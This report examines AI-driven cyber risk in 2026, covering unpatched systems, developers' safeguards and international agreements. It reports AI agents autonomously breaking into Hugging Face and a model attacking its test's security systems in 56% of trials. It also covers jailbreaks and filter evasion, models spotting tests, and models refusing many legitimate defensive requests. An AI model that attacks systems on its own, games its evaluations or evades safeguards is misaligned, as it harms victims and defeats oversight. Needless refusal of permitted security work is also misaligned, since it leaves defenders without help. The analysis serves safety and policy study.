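Hospitals and small firms are likely to be worse off for some years. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, the free patient-records software that Baines describes. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoy copies of it in seven countries. Attackers began exploiting five of the newly published flaws within 24 hours of the flaws being assigned CVE numbers, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. A clinic without its own IT staff can't respond in a day, whether or not the attackers use AI.

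These organisations gain from AI mainly through their suppliers, because they can't fix most of the software they use themselves. Just Security expects many of them to move to cloud services that a few large companies protect. Those companies would do much of the patching, but a failure at one of them would affect many more organisations.

### Old industrial equipment

The computers that control pumps, turbines and production lines are even harder to repair. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic. The repair was simple, but Murphy and Stone write that owners of industrial control systems had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test the equipment's built-in software. This took weeks, and it never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business. AI that finds more flaws in such equipment may only add to the flaws its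 owners can't fix. Owners can still keep the equipment off the internet and monitor the network around it.

Slayton gives a reason to worry less about precise sabotage. An attacker who wants a machine to fail in a particular way has to understand both the machine and its computer, and engineers often pass on that knowledge without writing it down. Slayton's example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. AI can't easily supply knowledge that nobody has written down. But a determined state may accept the expense, and an attacker who only wants to shut down a plant needs to know much less about it.

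### The transition and the long run

Murphy and Stone expect AI to favour defenders significantly in the long run, because it will catch many flaws before new code reaches users. For now this advantage is small, since most code in use was written before such checks existed and models are worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. The NCSC also thinks AI can be good for security overall, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, but its head expects AI to first expose organisations that have neglected basic security.

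The long-run gain isn't certain either, because AI lets people write far more software. Murphy and Stone take no position on whether the extra code will cancel out the improvement in each part of it.

The transition will last as long as old, unrepaired systems stay in use, which for industrial equipment could be decades. Glasswing gave defenders a much shorter head start. About seven months after the project began, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a later Mythos model at attacking simulated networks. By then, open-source maintainers had repaired between 4% and 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

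## What do AI developers do to prevent misuse, and how well does it work?

Developers of closed-weight models combine several safeguards, because each one fails in some cases. They make these safeguards stricter for models they judge to be more dangerous. The newest models with these safeguards refuse most of the clearly harmful requests in tests, but they also refuse a lot of legitimate security work.

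### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

The large developers publish safety frameworks, documents that set out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe something the model can do. These thresholds are a compromise between two alternatives, which the Frontier Model Forum compared in its February 2026 report. Computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a model that needed more of it isn't always more dangerous. Expected harm is closer to what matters, but nobody can estimate it reliably.

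OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. It rates a model High for cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It rates a model Critical if the model meets either of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them.
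- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new attack strategy against well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

These definitions leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and the Forum found little agreement among companies about what counts as good security. Several companies also set thresholds at "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker without defining those words.

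### The first Critical model

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

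Some of the strongest evidence came from the tests, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in which Astra broke into a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, and could run up to 64 additional agents. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra first escaped the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to make the exploit work on the official release. It finished the operating-system exploit within 12 hours.

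Expert guidance therefore can't explain why Astra did better here than in Irregular's tests, although more time and more agents might.

It is debatable whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI had other evidence, including the zero-days Astra found during benchmark tests, but the rating was still a judgement. The cautious rating seems right, because underrating a dangerous model could do far more damage than overrating a safer one. AISI's later results on Zero Energy also support the rating, although the models in that test didn't have to break in from outside.

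### What release required

Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs strong safeguards during development as well as after release. These have to stop people from misusing the model and stop the model from attacking systems on its own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

To check for the second danger, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave the models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. This is a big improvement, but OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't prove the model is reliable elsewhere. One reason is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

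OpenAI based its planning for misuse on three possible disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions of dollars. Outside organisations had tested the model, but OpenAI's own leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed them and made a recommendation. The company published only a summary of its assessment because the full version could help attackers.

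### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. As recently as January, according to the Forum, Anthropic's framework also listed "cyber operations", such as finding new chains of zero-day exploits. The current policy focuses on the most extreme catastrophes and leaves other concerns to Anthropic's usage rules. Anthropic's models still have strict cyber safeguards, but outsiders have no preset threshold to compare them with.

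Anthropic also separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It won't commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. This is a real problem, but Anthropic's refusal makes its firm promises weaker than its recommendations. In exchange, it promises a public report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them.

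Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Before releasing such a model to the public, the company must write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and have an internal body approve it.

When Google DeepMind weighs this risk, it may consider whether another public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for any one release, since an attacker who already has such a model gains little from a second. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least protected model would lower the standard for all the others. Developers could already cite Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's tasks, to justify weaker safeguards on models of similar ability.

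A review of the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that it still depends on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. OpenAI's decision to release Astra similarly depended on OpenAI's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Training models to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding it for similar behaviour. The Forum notes that this changes how the model responds without removing the underlying skill. Further training can undo the refusal behaviour, and a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model give help it should refuse, can bypass it. Methods that remove the skill are still mostly experimental.

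OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts asking for disallowed help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison exaggerates Sol's weakness, because OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts to defeat its earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra's score isn't only a result of training against the same attacking model.

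OpenAI ran this test without its filters and account monitoring, so the other 8.5% isn't the share of attacks that would succeed against the public product. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one prompt will probably resist similar ones, but the calculation still shows why developers don't rely on refusals alone.

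Cybersecurity was also Astra's weakest category, whereas the model refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the jailbreak prompts about biology and violence. This may be partly because cybersecurity information is dual use, meaning it can help both defenders and attackers.

### Filters

A filter is software, separate from the model, that checks what users ask and what the model writes. OpenAI's filter for Astra works in two stages. A fast classifier first identifies whether a message concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a slower model compares the response with OpenAI's rules and can block it.

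For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns of activity inside Astra while it generates text. If these patterns suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output until another check finishes. This kind of monitoring takes little computing power, but developers have to rebuild it for each new model.

Filters can stop a request that the model itself fails to refuse. However, dual use is a problem for filters too, because making a filter stricter stops more attackers but also blocks more defenders. Filters also add cost and delay to every conversation they check.

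### Getting past the safeguards

Testers and attackers have both got past the safeguards on earlier models. OpenAI expects some jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran automated searches for weaknesses in the model and its filters together. One part of this work used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours (23 years) on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Older jailbreaks no longer led to successful exploits on ExploitBench.

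Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak counted only if it got the model to give forbidden help, and OpenAI judged its severity partly by how capable the model remained afterwards. The companies could see which safeguard had blocked them, which ordinary users can't. OpenAI's own testers had even more information, including the model's private reasoning and the filters' internal rules, which may explain why they succeeded and the companies didn't. The companies' result is encouraging, but they tested for a limited time, and attackers can keep looking for as long as the model is available.

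### Monitoring and banning accounts

A request that looks harmless by itself may look different alongside the user's other requests, so OpenAI checks each account for suspicious patterns, such as repeated attempts to build exploits. It can respond by monitoring the account more closely, making Astra refuse most dual-use requests from it, or banning the user. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label requests by user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the business's other users.

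Monitoring can stop a long campaign, but it often detects misuse too late to prevent the first harm. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 group only after the group had started its attacks. A banned user may also use another account or switch to an open-weight model. Human review is slow, and reviewers can struggle to tell an attacker from a defender who spends all day testing exploits.

Bans and refusals can still be worthwhile if they make crime less convenient, as they seem to have done for the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied. But no developer has published an estimate of how many attacks its safeguards have prevented. Such an estimate would be hard to make because a would-be attacker who gives up leaves little evidence.

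### Trusted access for defenders

Checking who their users are can help developers restrict attackers without also restricting defenders. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved organisations and individuals a more permissive version of its models, called Daybreak Blue. Individual members must turn on stronger account security, and OpenAI still monitors what they do.

In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access completed 92%. For simulated attacks like those that security teams run with permission, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task that involved finding, analysing or patching a flaw. It completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, many of which presumably fall outside the programme's purpose.

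An attacker who took over a trusted account would gain a great deal. The Forum warns that people can fake credentials, change jobs or misuse legitimate access from inside a company. Stricter vetting reduces these risks but shuts out small organisations that don't have the staff to complete it, including many of the hospitals and small firms that AI-driven attacks are likely to hurt most. OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to expand from there.

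### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

The strictest way to control access is not to release a model publicly. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access to 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations. It also published a 244-page description of the model, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic said it wanted to release models of this ability widely once it had better safeguards.

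The main argument for withholding Mythos Preview was that doing so gave defenders a head start. Just Security considers this approach especially suitable for cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same skill to repair software before attackers obtain it. The US government had largely left safeguards to AI companies, so it isn't clear that anyone else would have restricted the model if Anthropic had not.

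Critics objected to Anthropic choosing which organisations could take part. Most of those it selected were American, and European allies asked why a private US company was making decisions that affected their national security. Schools, hospitals and utilities outside the programme had to rely on others to fix the software they used. Anthropic also didn't have complete control over who could join. The US government reportedly opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, although Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

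These objections apply more strongly to Anthropic's choice of partners than to its decision to withhold the model. A public release would have given access to European governments and hospitals, but also to criminals on the same day. If a government or an international body had been ready to choose the defenders, it could have chosen a fairer group.

Another criticism concerns Anthropic's motives. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the announcement to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI feared people would use to spread disinformation. The public later embraced much more capable models. The article says Anthropic's caution may be justified but has "elements of a publicity stunt". Anthropic probably did benefit from the attention, but AISI and Mozilla had their own evidence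 that the model was unusually capable.

Restricting access to a model also works only if the restriction holds and competitors don't quickly release something similar. At least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5 to the public, but it was much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, the skill that worried people most, so defenders kept some of their head start.

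### When safeguards block defenders

Strict safeguards hindered Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), leading models refused to help with important parts of the company's defensive work, so it ran open-weight models itself. A trusted-access programme might have solved the problem, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

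Saebo and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how often this happens. It contains 430 tasks, each based on software with a known vulnerability or a security puzzle. Every task has three phases, which the model attempts separately:

1. In the analysis phase, it finds and explains a flaw.
2. In the proof-of-concept phase, it shows that a described flaw is real, for example by making the program crash.
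3. In the exploit phase, it uses the flaw to achieve an attacker's goal, such as reading private data.

The researchers count requests for analysis as safe and requests for exploits as risky. Proofs of concept fall in between, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a working exploit. Counting ratings of 1 and 2 as safe gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

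Researchers tested this dividing line by giving two open-weight models finished proofs of concept and asking for exploits. With level 4 proofs, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27. However, the experts gave the same rating in only about half of their paired comparisons, and 18% of the time they disagreed about which side of the line a request belonged on. A filter therefore can't be expected to classify every request correctly.

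The researchers tested seven closed-weight and three open-weight models. Five of the closed-weight models refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The table compares four of the models with a simple rule that accepts all analysis and refuses everything else.

| | Safe requests accepted | Risky requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 100% |
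| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 100% | 0% |

Astra's results nearly match the simple rule's because it behaved almost the same way, refusing every proof of concept and only five analysis requests. None of the ten models did better overall than the rule. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, even refused the safer proofs of concept more often than the riskier ones.

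For the closed models, 99.5% of the refusals came from the developers' filters or from a switch to a different model, rather than from the main model. This suggests that developers could reduce unnecessary refusals by improving their filters, without retraining the models. However, a filter often acted before the model could respond, so the figure doesn't show whether the models would have helped with the filters off.

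Some filters also acted too late. In 12 cases, an older model (Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra) produced a working proof of concept or exploit before the refusal came. Newer OpenAI models stopped much sooner, with Astra refusing immediately in 863 of 865 cases.

Defenders can't easily avoid refusals by explaining what they are doing. Three of the five models tested barely changed their behavior when a request included a plausible reason, such as work on a security team. Opus 5.5 became less willing to help with safe requests. This caution makes sense for the developer because an attacker can give the same explanation.

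The three open-weight models almost never refused. They completed 62% to 68% of the safe requests that the researchers could check, and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. For publicly known flaws like these, the closed models' safeguards may therefore inconvenience defenders more than attackers, who can use an open-weight model instead. The argument for strict safeguards is stronger when the task is finding zero-days in well-protected software, because the best closed models are still ahead there and attackers have fewer alternatives.

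## What have governments said and done together about AI and cyberattacks?

Governments have jointly warned about AI-driven cyberattacks since 2023, and some now test AI models together. But nearly everything they have signed is voluntary. The main exceptions are the European Union's AI law, which covers developers who offer their models in any of its 27 member states, and a narrower law in California.

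### Four summits

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that they were "especially concerned" about risks from the most capable models "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology".

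At the time this was mostly foresight. A month later, Ullah and colleagues reported in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* that leading models did poorly at finding flaws in realistic code. The declaration covers both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", so it applies to the break-in at Hugging Face as well as to campaigns by spies and criminals. But the countries promised only to study the risks together and to write their own policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances". They set no deadlines and agreed on no measures specific to cyberattacks.

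At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and invest in protecting unreleased model weights from theft. OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks, so the main effect was to spread the practice to other developers. Each company still chose its own thresholds, so Anthropic's current policy can have none for cyberattacks.

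Security was almost absent from the Paris summit in February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed a declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025). The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* notes that the declaration contains nothing concrete about AI risks. The British government said it refused partly because the text did too little to address "harder questions around national security".

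*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk at the summit as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Groups that wanted to present work on new security threats had to do so in hotels around the city. Another RUSI paper, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, calls the summit a successful fundraiser. Seven months after the summit, Chinese state-sponsored spies used Claude for most of the hands-on work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations.

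At the Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, but it contained only voluntary initiatives. The clearest joint statement on cyber risk from these summits was therefore still the one from 2023, when AI models were less capable of carrying out cyberattacks.

### A shared scientific assessment

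The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it creates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 independent experts contribute. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts but do not control the text. The report does not recommend policies, so governments that want different policies can more easily accept the same evidence.

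The February 2026 edition found that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in real cyber operations, but that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without people. Both findings fitted the evidence available then. People had made the most important decisions in the GTG-1002 campaign, and no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

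The second finding began to go out of date in April, when Mythos Preview completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts. That was not yet reliable, but in November GPT-6.2 Astra achieved reliable success on Zero Energy, with 12 successes in 12 runs. Between those tests, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days with nobody directing them. The finding as written no longer holds, although live defenders might still stop such attacks.

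A yearly report will often have this problem. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows almost sixfold between editions. Governments can still use a yearly report to agree on which evidence to accept, but they need more frequent tests to know what the latest models can do.

### Testing models together

Some of those tests are joint. In late 2024 the British and American institutes together tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, including their hacking abilities. In July 2026 they did the same kind of testing on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Testers don't need anyone's permission to test an open-weight model, but for a closed-weight model the institutes need the developer to give them access, especially if they want to switch off the safeguards.

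A wider group of national institutes has worked together since November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member. In 2025 the network ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, with the British institute leading the cybersecurity part. The main aim was to improve the tests, not to rank the models.

Differences in how countries test models matter for any future agreement. A model's score on a cyber range depends heavily on its token budget, its tools and how many attempts it gets. If one country's institute allowed 10 million tokens and another's allowed 100 million, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Their governments might then argue about whether the model was dangerous, when the results differed because of the test set-up.

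### Warnings from security agencies

The most urgent joint warning came from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 22 June 2026, six heads of the members' cybersecurity agencies, two of them American, signed *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They thought the most advanced models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, and warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated just as quickly.

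The agencies asked business leaders as well as technical staff to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access to critical systems and rehearse their response to a break-in. The agencies said that "these actions are not new".

CyberScoop notes that the agencies did not specifically cite secret sources for their conclusion. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much of the warning rested on intelligence and how much on public tests and incidents. CyberScoop also took the agencies to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available within the year.

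The forecast about AI's abilities has held up well so far. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks after the statement, and in November anyone could download a model that performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges. The evidence of harm is weaker. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the warning, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

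Six weeks later the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, still warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). His reasoning was close to that of the sceptics who think AI mostly exploits familiar weaknesses. He thought the danger came from flaws that organisations had "tolerated for far too long", which attackers could now find and use on a much larger scale.

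Martin mentions that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, and China's top intelligence official have given warnings similar to those from the Five Eyes.

On 1 December the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its security standards. But it cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably defeat any well-protected organisation. It advised that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are now probably out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes much of the NCSC's advice.

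The NCSC also wants organisations to patch systems connected to the internet "within hours (rather than days)". The organisations in Verizon's data would have to patch hundreds of times faster to follow this advice, and most have no legal duty to follow it. Before WannaCry, English hospitals also received good advice from a body that couldn't enforce it.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit, it deals with cyber risk directly. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes these commitments:

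- Governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for testing advanced models, with a particular focus on misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).
- They will work on sharing information and early warnings, and they recognise the value of better reporting of "serious cyber and AI control incidents".
- Developers will build ways to shut down models that are within their control, including during training and internal use.

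These commitments respond to OpenAI's failure in July to notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Both companies signed the Call.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. These three countries probably joined late, since the declaration is open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page. The Dutch list also leaves out Sakana AI, one of the ten companies on the Canadian list, without explanation.

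Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. These absences matter more than the late signatures. The US government had already chosen a different approach. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

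The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Call is too weak, and the wording supports this. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the signers recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The strongest passage is a promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but it requires nothing of developers where there are no such standards.

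The versions also differ on verification, meaning checks that others are keeping their promises. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text both include it among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not. None of the versions gives a country the right to inspect another country's models.

The signers took even less action on open-weight models. They acknowledge the risk of "abliteration" (altering a model to remove its trained refusals) and want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development, but they don't explain how to reduce the risk while doing so. A shutdown mechanism also wouldn't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

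### The United Nations

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017.

On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other. For example, a country whose companies use models like OpenAI's would benefit from hearing about a case like the Hugging Face one before something similar happened there.

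The request doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so someone else will have to pursue it. The summit's declaration mainly calls for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Most of these countries have no institute like AISI and without that investment would have to rely on other countries' tests.

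Cyberattacks were only a small part of Guterres's case. In a speech to the Security Council the next day, he concentrated on weapons, human control over the use of force, and false information. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes or describes him mentioning cyberspace only once, as one of several areas where AI could amplify risks. He also asked for common ways to evaluate and verify the risks of advanced models, which would presumably include their hacking abilities.

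The UN has discussed how states should behave in cyberspace for much longer than it has discussed advanced AI. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. For example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyberattacks, and they should encourage people to report vulnerabilities. In its final report in July 2025, a working group open to all member states noted that AI could create new vulnerabilities and new ways to attack. Its members agreed to continue the talks in a permanent forum.

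These norms apply whatever tools an attacker uses, so a spy agency that uses an AI agent to attack a foreign hospital breaks the same norm as one whose staff carry out the attack themselves. But the norms are a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack, because no state ordered it and nothing suggests that the US government knowingly allowed it.

### What is legally binding?

Some binding international law already covers attackers. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to make it a crime to intentionally enter a computer system without permission. This includes someone who uses an AI agent to break in. But the treaty gives little guidance on developers who make a dangerous model available, or whose agents break into a company that nobody meant to attack.

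Two laws put duties on AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A 2025 code of practice explains how, and lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that developers must always consider. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply either way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

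| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| What counts as cyber risk | Helping people carry out large, sophisticated attacks, including by making attacks easier for less skilled people | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight |
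| How bad the harm must be | No fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish and follow a framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

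The EU's rules cover both uplift and autonomy, while California's definition of a catastrophic cyber risk covers only autonomy. GTG-1002 would probably fall outside California's definition because people approved the main steps. The damage threshold is also very high, at $1 billion. The ransomware attack on Ireland's health service caused direct costs of €51 million in 2021, far below that threshold. If an AI agent had carried out the whole attack alone, deaths or serious injuries among patients could still have brought it within the definition.

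The EU's requirement that developers report incidents may not cover models kept for internal use, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. Neither law limits how good a model may be at hacking. Developers decide in their own frameworks how much risk is acceptable, and the authorities can penalise them for failing to do the required assessments or reports. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

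## Why do governments and researchers agree on cyber risk more readily than on other AI risks?

Governments can agree on cyber risk fairly easily because cyberattacks already do a lot of damage, and researchers can use a simulated network to test whether a model is able to carry one out. Governments agree about as widely that AI must not help terrorists make biological weapons, but they have less evidence to show each other. They don't even agree on what danger loss of human control poses. This doesn't mean that cyber is the most severe of the three risks.

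### How new is the agreement?

McGlynn, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared 44 policy documents, gathered in 2024, from American and Chinese governments and companies. The two countries' concerns overlapped most on transparency and reliability, quite strongly on chemical and biological weapons, and only somewhat on cyber risk. The American documents discussed autonomy and loss of control far more than the Chinese ones did.

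By mid-2026, cyber was near the top of the agenda in international discussions of AI risk. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a July commentary from the Geneva security think tank GCSP, lists four dangers that worry very different governments: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that nobody can reliably control. It lists cyber first, but adds that almost no government disputes the biological risk. That same month, former US officials Edelman and Hass discussed the planned talks between Washington and Beijing in *From Geneva* (2026). Hass thought the issues "most animating right now" were AI's effect on cyber threats and on critical infrastructure.

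The main question is why cyber rose up the agenda within about two years. Some of the usual explanations can't account for this alone, because they were already true in February 2025, when the Paris summit almost ignored security. Countries ran the same software then, had cybersecurity agencies and faced the same criminals.

### Damage that has already happened

Governments have already seen serious cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski mention ransomware that halted health services and fuel pipelines, and a 2022 campaign that led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. They also cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund report that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017.

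People carried out those attacks with little or no help from AI, so the cases show how bad an attack can be but not how much AI adds. The evidence about AI came later, when Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign nine months after the Paris summit and announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI.

That order of events doesn't prove that one caused the other, but at least one Chinese institute seems to have treated an American company's model as evidence of a shared problem. During Trump's visit to Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Chinese think tank, published an essay on US-China relations. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that the essay cited Mythos as an example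 of how fast AI was advancing.

Visible harm probably best explains the timing, although as of September nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the rise in AI's abilities. Governments could instead see past damage by human attackers, a few striking AI incidents and many test results.

### Tests with a clear result

In a cyber test, a model either takes control of the simulated network or it doesn't. This makes it easier for an official who distrusts AI companies to accept a claim about hacking than one about, for example, manipulation. The NCSC's tests measured progress by counting the steps of a simulated attack that a model completed. The best model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier.

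Clear tests also suit cautious diplomacy. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries concentrate on narrow risks they can treat as technical problems, with AI hacking first on the list. It calls for regular contact between government experts, not a negotiation in which each side gives something up. In June 2026, Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the US government up to 30 days of access to advanced models before release. GCSP describes the scheme as built around cybersecurity. Good tests probably influenced that choice, but this is an inference.

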